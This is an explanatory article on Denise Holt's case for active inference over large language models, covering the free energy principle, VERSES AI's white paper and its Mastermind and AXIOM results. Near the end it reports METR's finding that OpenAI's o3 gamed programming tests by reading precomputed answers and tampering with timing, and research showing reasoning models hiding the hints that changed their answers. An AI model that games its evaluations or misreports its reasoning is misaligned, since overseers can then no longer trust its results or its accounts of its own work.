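# Denise Holt's case for active inference over large language models

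## Active inference and the 2022 paper that Holt took up

Denise Holt, a technology educator and podcaster, has argued since 2023 that active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, is the right foundation for artificial intelligence. Her podcast and newsletter are both called *Spatial Web AI*. *Who is Denise Holt?*, the biography on the website of AIX Global Innovations, the company she later founded, also lists a seven-course certificate for executives and the public sessions she has held monthly since January 2024. In June 2023 she presented her case in a livestream of the Active Inference Institute. The biography calls the record of that talk a "citable preprint", but the deposit, the Institute's *Active Inference AI & the Spatial Web* (2023), is a transcript of the livestream, not a research paper.

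Holt expects active inference to displace large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and use tools. It is one product of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their weights to reduce error.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed active inference and joined VERSES AI as chief scientist in December 2022. Holt took up the idea of building AI on active inference from *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024). This white paper first appeared in 2022, and its current text dates from January 2024.

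### Free energy and a wet street

Active inference starts from a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce what an agent observes. An agent can be an animal, a robot or a program. Its "beliefs" are probabilities and don't imply that it is conscious.

Suppose an agent indoors has to judge whether it has rained. Its model puts the chance of rain at 0.2. It puts the chance of a wet street at 0.9 if it has rained and at 0.2 if it has not, since a cleaning lorry may have passed. A camera then shows a wet street. The agent should now think rain more likely, and the theory determines by how much. The right belief is the one that minimises a quantity called variational free energy, for which Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, give the standard expressions:

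F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state (rain or no rain), o is the observation (a wet street), p is the generative model and q is the agent's current belief. E_q is an average weighted by that belief. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation under the model. Because the KL divergence is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the belief is exactly right given the model.

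The overall chance of a wet street is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the surprise is −ln 0.34, or 1.08 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the agent leaves its belief in rain at 0.2, F is 1.31. If it moves to 0.53, which is 0.18 / 0.34, F falls to its minimum of 1.08. If it overshoots to 0.9, F is 1.40.

Writing F a third way, as complexity minus accuracy, explains the overshoot. Complexity is how far the belief is from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. A belief of 0.9 explains the wet street better than one of 0.53, but it is too far from what the agent had reason to think beforehand. Friston and his co-authors see this trade-off as a form of Occam's razor.

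For a problem with two hidden states, all this is a longer way of applying Bayes' rule. Free energy becomes useful when a model has too many states to compute p(o) by summing over them. Friston and colleagues concede that probabilistic models bring "severe computational challenges" of this kind, and they rely on variational inference, which replaces the sum with a search for the q that minimizes F. The search is usually approximate, and the theory does not establish how well it scales to large problems, so that has to be tested empirically.

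So far the agent only perceives. To choose an action, it needs a score for observations it has not yet made, which the theory calls expected free energy. Albarracin and colleagues write this as the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts from an action and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain in its observations even if it knew the hidden state. An agent that keeps the sum low will pursue the outcomes it prefers and also seek information.

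Suppose that the agent in the street example has not yet looked at anything and has no preference about what it sees. It can either glance at the street or read a rain gauge that is right 99 times in 100. The glance would bring an expected 0.18 nats of information about rain and the gauge 0.45, so the gauge has the lower expected free energy. The agent therefore reads the gauge without being offered a reward. A strong preference for staying dry could reverse the choice if the gauge stood in the garden. Friston and his co-authors connect this information-seeking with the statistical theory of experimental design and with earlier work on artificial curiosity, and they treat Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference.

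Active inference rests on a much broader thesis, the free energy principle. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mathematical statement about systems that interact with their surroundings across a boundary, and applies it to organelles, organisms and societies. On this view, any system that keeps itself intact can be described as minimising variational free energy. The white paper extends this to rocks, whose interiors in a weak sense "track" the temperature outside.

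This breadth limits the principle's use in an argument about AI. If it describes rocks and brains equally well, an engineer cannot use it alone to determine which design will work best. Friston and his co-authors cite a proof that a standard class of neural networks minimises free energy, and they call their framework "integrative, rather than adversarial" towards existing methods. Holt draws a sharper contrast between active inference and deep learning than they do.

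### The white paper

The white paper has twenty authors, all of whom list the VERSES laboratory as an affiliation. Many also hold posts at universities or research institutes, and two, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, founded VERSES. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) later published the paper in the journal *Collective Intelligence*. They introduce it as "a vision of research and development" for the next decade and beyond, and they qualify most of their claims about the future with "we believe" or "we argue".

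They define intelligence as an agent's ability to gather evidence for its own model of the world it senses, which they call "self-evidencing". The agent does this at several speeds. The agent at the window infers when it revises its belief about rain. It learns when, after many mornings, it revises the 0.2 that stands for the cleaning lorry. It selects a model when it drops the lorry from its picture of the world or adds a burst pipe. In each case it seeks the simplest adequate account of what it observes.

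The second main idea is that intelligence in nature comes in nested groups. Cells make up brains, and fish in a school sense gradients of light that no single fish can detect. Friston and colleagues therefore expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across all domains) and superintelligence to come from networks of people and machines, while others expect them to come from one very large model. They call the result shared intelligence and lay out a path to it in stages. The table lists their grades and time frames from the January 2024 text beside the years Holt gave readers in January 2023.

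| Stage | What the system does | Proof of principle | Time frame, 2024 text | Time frame, Holt 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Maps inputs to outputs, as deep learning does | Current AI | Present | Now |
| S1, sentient | Updates beliefs and acts to gain information and reach preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months | 2 years |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting; equated with AGI | Established | 1 year | 4 years |
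| S3, sympathetic | Models the perspective of users and other agents | Provisional | 2 years | 8 years |
| S4, shared | Forms a collective with people and other agents; equated with superintelligence | Aspirational | 8 years | 16 years |

"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory impressions, and a footnote in the white paper rules out any claim about consciousness. Friston and colleagues count a software instance of the mathematics as a proof of principle, so "established" at stage S2 means that somebody has programmed an agent that plans over its own future beliefs. Researchers have done that in small simulated worlds. Such agents are far from AGI, and equating the two is the least supported step in the plan.

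The white paper contains no new experiment. It relies on mathematical arguments, examples from biology and an appendix of earlier applications. Most of these applications are simulations of brain function, such as habit formation, reading, hallucinations and the neglect of one side of the visual field after brain damage. Another compares active inference with reinforcement learning on the video game Doom, where active inference did well. These applications are reasonable evidence that the method can produce sensible behaviour in problems of modest size, but hardly any evidence about planetary networks, a limit the white paper acknowledges by grading S4 as "aspirational".

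### Pooling beliefs

Friston and colleagues explain belief sharing with the example of an elephant in a dark room. One person who feels around and finds a tail, some legs and then a trunk will conclude that there is an elephant, but six people who call out what they feel will reach that conclusion sooner. Friston and colleagues point out that this works only if all six share part of a generative model, meaning that they already have the ideas of tail, leg and trunk, and words for them.

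This works by message passing on a factor graph, which breaks a probability model into pieces that multiply together. Connected pieces exchange messages that summarise beliefs. The model of the wet street has two pieces. The prior contributes 0.2 for rain and 0.8 against, and the wet street contributes 0.9 and 0.2. The products are 0.18 and 0.16, which rescale to a belief in rain of 0.53, as before. If a second agent with the same model reports that another street is wet too, its message multiplies these products by 0.9 and 0.2 again. They become 0.162 and 0.032, and the belief in rain rises to 0.84.

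That step is sound only if the two reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether it rained, the state of one street gives no further information about the other. If both agents are watching the same street, the second report repeats the first and the belief should stay at 0.53. An agent that moves to 0.84 has counted one observation twice. A lorry that cleans both streets on one round would cause a milder form of the same error. This is a serious difficulty in a large network, where reports pass through many agents.

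Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, addressed part of it in a simulation. Three agents sit back to back, each seeing about a third of the horizon, while a figure circles them for eight time steps. When the agents broadcast their beliefs, the third agent has located the figure by the third step. Without broadcasts, it remains unsure until the fifth, when the figure comes into its view. Agents cannot hear their own broadcasts, a restriction meant to keep them from counting their own beliefs twice. It is less clear what prevents a belief from returning through a neighbour that has absorbed it.

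The agents in this simulation also exchange whole beliefs, including their priors. If the two street-watchers did the same, they would count the low prior for rain twice and end at 0.56 instead of 0.84. That would be correct if each had separate grounds for thinking rain unlikely, but wrong if both had taken the prior from the same weather record. In another simulation, three agents that began without a common code developed one, which is relevant to how the shared vocabulary might arise. These simulations used a toy world with nine locations, and the researchers had written its structure into every agent. Real devices from different makers would not start with that knowledge. A footnote in the white paper also cites work in which agents that prefer certain partners end up in echo chambers.

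Messages between real devices would have to identify which part of the shared model they concern and where they come from. Friston and colleagues therefore conclude that the first step towards shared intelligence is a common modelling language and a message protocol with spatial addresses. The Spatial Web's role is to provide both. Devices and agents use HSML (Hyperspace Modeling Language) to describe places, things and permissions, and HSTP (Hyperspace Transaction Protocol) to exchange those descriptions. In No Way Out's *Explainable AI*, a podcast episode from 2023, Holt presented the Spatial Web as the next step after a web of pages. In her account, every person, place or thing becomes locatable, with rules about who may have access. She gave the example of a European drone project in which VERSES worked on turning airspace law into a form that drones can follow. VERSES developed the protocol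 and donated it to the IEEE, the engineering body that also maintains the Wi-Fi standards. Holt joined the working group, and the IEEE approved the standard, IEEE 2874-2025, on 29 May 2025. She calls it the third foundational protocol of the internet. Approval means that a committee has agreed on a specification, but the standard would need wide adoption to join the protocols that carry today's web. It also does not require active inference, since an agent of any design, including an LLM, could in principle read and write descriptions in a common language.

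### Holt's retelling

Holt's *AGI Is Inevitable and It's Coming Faster Than You Think* (January 2023) presented the white paper to general readers. She quotes it accurately and at length, including its definition of intelligence and a passage on protecting people's individuality. She explains the free energy principle as the idea that agents try to reduce the gap between what they expect and what happens, which is a fair first approximation.

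Holt goes further than the paper in the sentences between her quotations from it. Friston and colleagues write that explicit generative models offer advantages that "may help address" the opacity of current AI, because a person can query such a model and examine its inferences afterwards. Holt writes that active inference within the Spatial Web "is a completely auditable system on every level", but no such system existed at the time. Her claim has some basis, since a person can read from the street model why the agent infers rain, and nobody can do that by looking at the weights of a large neural network. But the street model has only two states, and neither Holt nor Friston and colleagues answer whether a human auditor could still read a model with millions of interacting factors.

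Holt treats AGI the same way. The white paper hypothesizes a promising route, but Holt states that active inference with the Spatial Web "makes Artificial General Intelligence possible" and quotes Mapes as saying, in effect, that the roadmap now exists. Her list of stages gives the years but omits the grades, so readers can't tell from it that the last stage had no working demonstration even in software. On her timeline, AGI would arrive by this route at the start of 2027, four years after her article.

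VERSES used the same tone in its popular account of the paper. Its *Executive Summary of "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles"* says a stage S1 system has the ability "to solve almost any problem", a claim absent from the paper's definition of that stage, and promises that the company's work "will lead to ASI", meaning superintelligence. A writer who relied on this account would have missed much of the paper's hedging.

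The gap is wider in her article on "Shared Protentions", the 2024 paper by Albarracin and colleagues. Protention is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word for the implicit anticipation of what is about to happen, such as a listener's anticipation of the next note in a melody. Albarracin and colleagues ask how members of a group come to share anticipations and so act together. They first map Husserl's terms onto the parts of an active inference model, matching sensory data to observations and what a person perceives to inferred hidden states. They then describe each agent's boundary with a polynomial functor, a tool from category theory that lists the positions an agent can take and the inputs it can expect in each (someone with closed eyes does not expect to see). Finally, they join the agents' separate views into what they call a consensus topos, using sheaf theory, the mathematics of fitting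 compatible local pieces into a whole. The result is a formal language for describing shared goals. They present it as "some key first steps" towards a theory of collective action, and their intended readers include phenomenologists.

Holt (2024), in *VERSES AI's Revolutionary Framework Lays Down The Path to Natural Shared Super-Intelligence*, describes the same work as "cracking the code of shared intelligence". She explains protention well, with the example of a basketball player who passes to where a teammate is about to be, and she grants that many challenges remain. But she writes that the researchers "demonstrate" how networked agents align their expectations without explicit communication, when they offer a way to write such alignment down and do not build agents that achieve it. She singles out the integration with HSML as the truly groundbreaking part, but the abstract lists only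 phenomenology, active inference and category theory as what the paper unites.

Holt's largest step is to claim that the framework provides a principled way to embed human values in the Spatial Web, "ensuring" that the collective intelligences which emerge share people's goals. But a consensus topos represents whatever the agents agree on. A gang of thieves can have shared protentions as closely matched as a basketball team's, and the mathematics gives no basis for preferring either group. Friston and colleagues were more careful in the white paper that first interested her. They wrote that harms from bias and abuse of power "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means", and that regulation, social policy and ethical norms would probably be needed too.

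## The argument against large language models, from 2023

Holt made her fullest case against LLMs in "Unlocking the Future of AI: Active Inference vs LLMs", a 2023 article on the technology site HackerNoon. She grants that LLMs are good at producing content but argues that they can't learn as events unfold, act or explain themselves, which makes them unfit for jobs such as running a supply chain or flying a drone. Active inference agents, in her account, do all of this and also obey the law. Her October 2024 article for business leaders, *Active Inference AI*, repeats most of these points. By February 2025 she had published "The Dawn of True AI Agency", whose subtitle describes active inference as already "surpassing LLMs".

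### Learning after training

Holt writes that the operation of LLMs "solely depends on the data they were trained on". This is largely true of the weights, which are set during training and normally stay the same while people use the model. VERSES AI's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* makes the same complaint about networks "frozen" after training, though it concedes that transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, are more flexible than their predecessors.

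An LLM's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, however, because its output also depends on its context, which is all the text it is processing at that moment. If the context includes a report of a burst pipe, the model can treat a wet street as weaker evidence of rain. Researchers call this in-context learning. Developers also connect LLMs to search engines, which supply text written after training, and to files of notes that carry over from one session to the next. Bing Chat and Google Bard already had web search in 2023, so Holt's description did not fit two of the best-known products of that year. In 2024 she gave the example of an LLM trained on past sales that fails to adapt to a sudden change in the market without extensive retraining, but a company could give the model this week's figures instead.

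Part of Holt's complaint still holds. Context has a limited length, and notes help only if the system finds the right one when it needs it. An active inference agent that revises its estimate of how often the cleaning lorry passes keeps the new value in its model, which is an advantage provided the designer has made that quantity adjustable. But an agent that never stops learning can drift away from the version that passed its safety tests, or learn from a faulty sensor. Developers who fix the weights know that users will get the model they tested.

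Holt cites "a recent paper by Google" as evidence that transformers "are unable to generalize beyond their training data". The paper she quotes is *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) by Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni. They trained small transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, and did not test ChatGPT or any other model trained on language. Each sequence came from a single mathematical function, and the model had to predict the next output. The functions belonged to a few families, such as linear functions and sine waves. When a family was well represented in training, the model recognised it from the examples and predicted almost as well as possible. Its predictions deteriorated on functions outside those families, such as a blend of a linear function and a sine wave.

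The paper reports "limited evidence" of generalisation beyond the training data, and Holt treats this as an inability of transformers in general. Results from a small network trained on only a few families of functions are weak evidence of how well a network trained on much of the internet can generalise. Yadlowsky and his co-authors concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how much the training data covers than on a general ability to generalise. This is a good reason to be careful with LLMs on unfamiliar tasks. But active inference agents have a similar limit, since the agent at the window cannot infer a burst pipe until its model includes pipes.

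### Acting and perceiving the result

Holt also calls LLMs "passive systems" that cannot act on their environment or test hypotheses by exploring it. The best reply comes from Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), who use active inference themselves. *Predictive Minds* argues that LLMs are unusual active inference agents. Like other such agents, an LLM has a generative model that learning adjusts to reduce prediction error. Its output also changes the world, because people publish it and carry out the plans it contains, and other software takes it as input. *Predictive Minds* therefore treats passivity as a matter of degree.

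They thought LLMs lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the result. In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit said that the loop from the model's actions back to its learning was "not really closed, or at least not really fast". Developers trained a new generation of models roughly once a year, and the effects of the old generation's actions mostly did not reach it.

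Kulveit and colleagues predicted that this would change, because companies would profit from models that adapt quickly and work independently. They described three routes, each with a tighter loop than the one before:

- Text that a model has written ends up on the web and in the next model's training data.
- Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions.
- The model updates continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

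They counted in-context learning, web search and training environments that reward actions as a minimal version of the loop.

By late 2026 that minimal version is routine. An agent built on an LLM can write a program, run it, read the error message, guess the cause, change one line and run it again, which is testing a hypothesis by acting. Holt's claim that LLMs cannot act is therefore now wrong. OODA Loop's *Agency and Agents*, a 2026 opinion brief, describes AI that can do hours of work and doesn't always wait for a person to assign the work. Its main evidence is an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The leading products still don't normally update their weights continuously, so the prediction has come true within tasks but only partly between them.

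A more careful version of her argument is about how a system acquires its model. Giovanni Pezzulo and co-authors, to whom Kulveit and colleagues reply, held that living things learn by acting with a purpose, so their knowledge rests on bodily experience and matters to them. An LLM starts from other people's descriptions and acts only later. Kulveit and his co-authors expected this difference to mostly disappear as the loop tightened. That seems more plausible for software, where an agent can observe nearly all the effects of its actions, than for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

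They were also less optimistic than Holt about agency. They compared an LLM to a person watching dozens of security cameras and trying to work out which figure on the screens is them. The person could find out by waving a hand, and they expected models that see the results of their actions to become more aware of their own situation in the same way. They also expected a drive to change the world to match the model's predictions. An agent can reduce prediction error by correcting its beliefs or by changing its surroundings, and other people may not want those changes.

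### Reading the reasons for a decision

In December 2023, Holt called active inference agents "explainable, programmable, and auditable" in HackerNoon's *A Pivotal Moment in AI*, and in 2024 she called active inference "fully explainable AI". She contrasts it with the "black boxes" of deep learning.

She is right about a small model. In the street example, an auditor can also test what makes the agent doubt that it has rained. If the auditor lowers the chance of a wet street without rain from 0.2 to 0.05, the agent's belief in rain rises from 0.53 to 0.82, so the cleaning lorry accounts for much of the doubt. Wilson (2026), in *Active Inference*, treats explainability as being able to trace an action causally to an agent's internal states, and this model easily meets that standard.

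It passes because a person chose and named the variables. If an agent learns its own variables from camera images, they have no labels, and someone has to work out that state 417 means "lorry", which is much like interpreting part of a neural network. Researchers who apply active inference to images often use neural networks for parts of the generative model anyway, which brings back the opacity. Large models are hard to audit even when every variable has a name. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million joint states. A factor graph keeps each piece small enough to read, but the auditor still has to understand how thousands of messages combined to produce one decision. An agent's report on its own reasoning would have to leave most of this out.

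Meanwhile, LLMs have become somewhat less opaque. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. They found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often picks possible rhyme words before it starts the second line. They could change the line by changing the features that represent those words. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

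The same study supports Holt on self-reports. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but it had used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a related problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When hints added to questions changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, its written reasoning mentioned them only about 25% of the time. An LLM's explanation of itself is therefore weak evidence of what it did. Holt has a good argument for preferring small, hand-built models where they can do the job, but she has not shown that an active inference system with an LLM's range would be any easier to interpret.

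### Laws as preferences

Holt writes that people can program human laws into active inference agents and "they will abide by them in real-time". The mathematics does not guarantee this, because an agent weighs its preferences against one another. A designer enters these preferences as prior beliefs, with a high probability for outcomes the agent should seek and a low one for outcomes it should avoid.

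Take a delivery drone. Its designer gives a probability of 0.99 to staying in permitted airspace and 0.01 to entering forbidden airspace. The designer also wants parcels to arrive on time, and gives that 0.999, leaving 0.001 for arriving late. Suppose that the two preferences are independent, that the drone knows exactly what each route will lead to, and that the routes are equally ambiguous. The risk part of expected free energy is then minus the logarithm of the preferred probability of each outcome, added up:

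Short cut through forbidden airspace, on time: −ln 0.01 − ln 0.999 = 4.61

Legal detour, late: −ln 0.99 − ln 0.001 = 6.92

The drone takes the shortcut because the designer penalized lateness more than breaking the law. Setting the probability of forbidden airspace to zero would make the penalty for entering it infinite. But any route with even a tiny predicted chance of a gust carrying the drone over the line would also have an infinite penalty, so the drone may be unable to rank its options. A separate barrier, such as a permission system that refuses take-off, is safer and would work equally well for a drone controlled by an LLM.

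This approach suits laws that consist of coordinates and times. Holt points to proofs of concept described in a July 2023 governance report by VERSES, the law firm Dentons and the Spatial Web Foundation, and credits them with "remarkable success" in programming AI to comply with human laws. Success with rules that can be turned into code would not show that the approach works for laws that require judgement. In her 2024 article, Holt promises compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, through agents that keep updating their models as standards change. But the GDPR requires, for example, weighing a company's legitimate interests against a person's rights, and someone has to make that judgement before it can be entered as a preference.

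VERSES has worked on making preferences easier to enter. *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025), a patent whose inventors include Friston and René, covers entering them in natural language. This would help people who can't write probability models, but it adds a translation step, which could turn "never fly over the prison" into a probability of 0.01 rather than zero.

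Holt's approach has one clear advantage here. An inspector who reads the drone's preferences before take-off can see that 0.001 is smaller than 0.01 and correct the mistake, which nobody can do with the weights of an LLM. But a bad goal will be corrected only if somebody recognises it as bad and has the authority to change it.

### Confident errors and gamed tests

The evidence that best supports Holt concerns two faults that LLMs still have. One is that they state falsehoods with confidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, explained part of the reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of LLMs give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so developers who train towards such tests encourage guessing. Kulveit and colleagues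 suggest a further cause. They compare an LLM's training to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, another speaker or a fantasy tale. A system that learns this way has no fixed position in the world from which to check what it hears. This is close to what Holt means when she says that LLMs lack grounding.

Friston's remedy is to make uncertainty part of the system. In an August 2025 interview published by VERSES AI, he said that an efficient system has to be able to "quantify, represent, encode, and store" its uncertainty. VERSES AI overstates the difference when it contrasts its agents, which attach a confidence score to an answer, with models that are wrong "with 100% certainty". An LLM does calculate a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, but the tone of its answer may not match those probabilities. An active inference agent's score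 is also only as good as its model. For example, if a pipe has burst, the street is wet whatever the weather. The belief in rain should then stay at 0.2, but an agent whose model doesn't include pipes will still report 0.53.

The other fault is gaming, in which a model trained to get a high score can learn to get it without doing the work. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported that recent models were cheating on its programming tasks. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster, it found the answer that the scoring program had already computed, and it tampered with the timing. Holt is right to see this as a serious problem for LLMs. But replacing the reward with a preferred observation doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that prefers to see a dry street could point its camera at a dry wall.

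### Friston, LeCun and Marcus

Holt often presents these arguments as a contest between scientists. Her HackerNoon article *Deep Learning is Rubbish*, about a panel at Davos in January 2024, takes its title from a remark by Friston. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Meta, was also on the panel and said that "the future of AI is non-generative". Holt called their visions "aligned, yet contrasting".

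That is a fair description. Both men think that LLMs are a poor model of how the world works. But LeCun wants neural networks, trained by deep learning, to predict abstract summaries of what will happen next without generating every word or pixel. Active inference depends on a generative model, so LeCun's slogan counts against Friston's approach as well as against LLMs. Friston's remark is much harsher than the conciliatory white paper he co-wrote. A response to Holt on Sapiens's website suggested that her title "might oversimplify" the discussion. It noted that both men wanted AI to use less energy, and saw active inference as one building block among several.

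In October 2025 Holt interviewed Friston and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised deep learning for years. AIX Global Innovations' summary of the resulting article repeats the "rubbish" remark and includes the suggestion that LeCun "might be missing the point about Active Inference". Marcus is an awkward ally for Holt because he argues for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, which is compatible with active inference but does not require it.

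Holt's case against LLMs gained further support in January 2026, when LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said at Davos that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. His opinion carries some weight because he leads the development of Gemini, one of the main LLMs. But neither man has adopted active inference as the alternative, so their agreement with Holt about LLMs does little to support her case for it.

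### Putting the two together

Several researchers no longer treat active inference and LLMs as alternatives. In *Active Inference Control*, a 2025 paper, an LLM does the reasoning, and a separate controller checks its direction at each step and steers it. The aim is to avoid spending the same amount of computation on easy and hard problems.

Other proposals go further and put the LLM inside an active inference agent. *The Missing Reward* (2025) proposes using the LLM as the agent's world model and choosing the agent's actions by minimising free energy. Designers would then not have to write the world model by hand. The paper cites the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which is that general methods with more computation tend to beat knowledge built in by people. This lesson poses a problem for Holt's case, because the variables that make a small active inference model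 readable are built-in knowledge of this kind.

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, tries to keep both the breadth of an LLM and the readable beliefs. Wen proposes that the agent hold its beliefs and goals as ordinary sentences, which people could read and correct. These sentences would be easier to check than weights, but they would be good safeguards only if they determined what the agent did. An LLM's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, as it did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints without mentioning them.

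## The VERSES AI results that Holt cited as proof, 2023 to 2025

Until 2026, Holt relied mainly on results from VERSES AI as evidence that active inference outperforms today's AI. She presented them as victories over deep learning as a whole, but only one of the three main comparisons was with an LLM.

### The appeal to OpenAI

On 19 December 2023 VERSES AI took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, addressed to the board of OpenAI. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, VERSES AI's chief executive, Gabriel René, wrote that his company qualified for this assistance. He announced "a significant internal breakthrough" in active inference, which he believed addressed the difficulty of computing with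 large probability models. He wrote that the resulting agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning with orders of magnitude less data.

The letter gives no benchmark score, does not describe the method and cites no paper where readers could check its claims. René also wrote that the company was "still in the early stages" of development, which fits poorly with a clause about projects close to AGI. He invited OpenAI to evaluate the work, so the letter was at most a request for a test. The company put the words "AGI Breakthrough" above the letter on its website, and Holt (2023) repeated them the next day in the headline of *VERSES AI Announces AGI Breakthrough*. René called active inference "complementary to LLMs", a more modest position than Holt's.

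### Mastermind

In December 2024 VERSES AI published a direct comparison with an LLM. Agents built with Genius, its commercial product, played the code-breaking game Mastermind against OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Holt headlined her article "VERSES AI Crushes OpenAI o1 in Head to Head Competition" and described the opponent as OpenAI's most advanced model. But o1-preview had come out in September, and OpenAI had released the full o1 on 5 December, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) records. VERSES AI said only the preview was available through OpenAI's API when it ran the test.

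Genius and OpenAI's o1-preview each played 100 games of Mastermind, with up to ten guesses per game. According to VERSES AI's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, Genius solved all 100 and o1-preview solved 71. Genius took 5 minutes 18 seconds in total on a 2021 laptop, and o1-preview took 12.5 hours. VERSES AI paid OpenAI $263 and estimated its own cost at five cents. Stockhouse (2025) reported a rerun in which the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved 45% of its games in 26 hours, at a cost of $38.94.

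These gaps are large, but the game suits a program that keeps track of every remaining possibility. The contest used the classic size of four positions and six colours. Genius opened every game with two reds and two blues, which suggests that codes could repeat a colour, as in the classic rules. If so, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible codes, and finding the right one takes log₂ 1,296 = 10.3 bits of information (one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question). After each guess the player learns how many pegs are the right colour in the right place, and how many are the right colour in the wrong place. There are 14 possible replies, so a reply can carry at most log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits.

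A program can list all 1,296 codes and, after each reply, delete every code that would have produced a different one. Suppose it guesses red, red, blue, blue and learns that nothing matches. The code then contains only the other four colours, which leaves 4⁴ = 256 candidates. No other reply to this opening leaves more candidates, and the opening yields 2.9 bits of information on average. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth showed that a player needs at most five guesses by always choosing the guess that leaves the fewest candidates in the worst case. His method opens with the same pattern.

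Mastermind has only 1,296 hidden states, and its feedback is always accurate. A laptop can apply Bayes' rule to it exactly, so the game doesn't need the approximation that free energy provides. Genius also averaged 5.6 guesses, more than Knuth's standard algorithm ever needs. VERSES AI did not include a conventional Mastermind program in the contest, so the result can't show what active inference contributed.

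The LLM had to do the same elimination in words. VERSES AI describes an exchange of text through the programming interface and mentions no tool for running code. With such a tool, an LLM could write and run the short elimination program, as LLM agents routinely do by late 2026. Still, the contest shows that o1-preview was unreliable at long chains of deduction. Given the same code in 25 games, it failed to find it in seven of them, and its guesses followed no visible pattern. VERSES AI thought o1-preview would probably have solved all 100 games without the limit of ten guesses, though at greater cost.

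In VERSES AI's *VERSES Genius™ Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, "Mastermind"* (2024), René presented the game as indicative of the reasoning needed for cybersecurity, fraud detection and financial forecasting. In those fields, nobody can list all the possibilities in advance, and the evidence is often misleading. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that a company with a small, fully specified problem should use a dedicated solver instead of paying for an LLM to reason through it.

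### AXIOM and the ten games

VERSES AI had also promised results on Atari video games. The Atari 100k challenge limits a system to 100,000 samples of play, equivalent to about two hours of human practice. VERSES AI later reported that Genius agents matched or exceeded leading deep learning systems with 90% less data. The company's most detailed evidence came from a different set of games.

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns simple games from screen pixels. The agent groups pixels into objects and assigns each object a type. It then learns a set of motions, such as falling or bouncing, and when objects switch between them, such as in a collision. When nothing in its model explains a new observation well, it adds a component. Every 500 frames, it checks whether it can merge components without loss. To act, it simulates many sequences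 of moves and favors those it predicts will bring reward or information.

The main opponent was Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, and another was BBF. Both use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards by trial and error. Neither is an LLM, so beating them is no evidence about LLMs. The table gives the total reward after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for a version of AXIOM that leaves the value of information out of its planning.

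| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

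AXIOM did better than DreamerV3 on seven games, worse on two and equally well on one. Its lead was decisive on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but several of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to reach the score that AXIOM had after 10,000. This is good evidence that the method can learn from little data.

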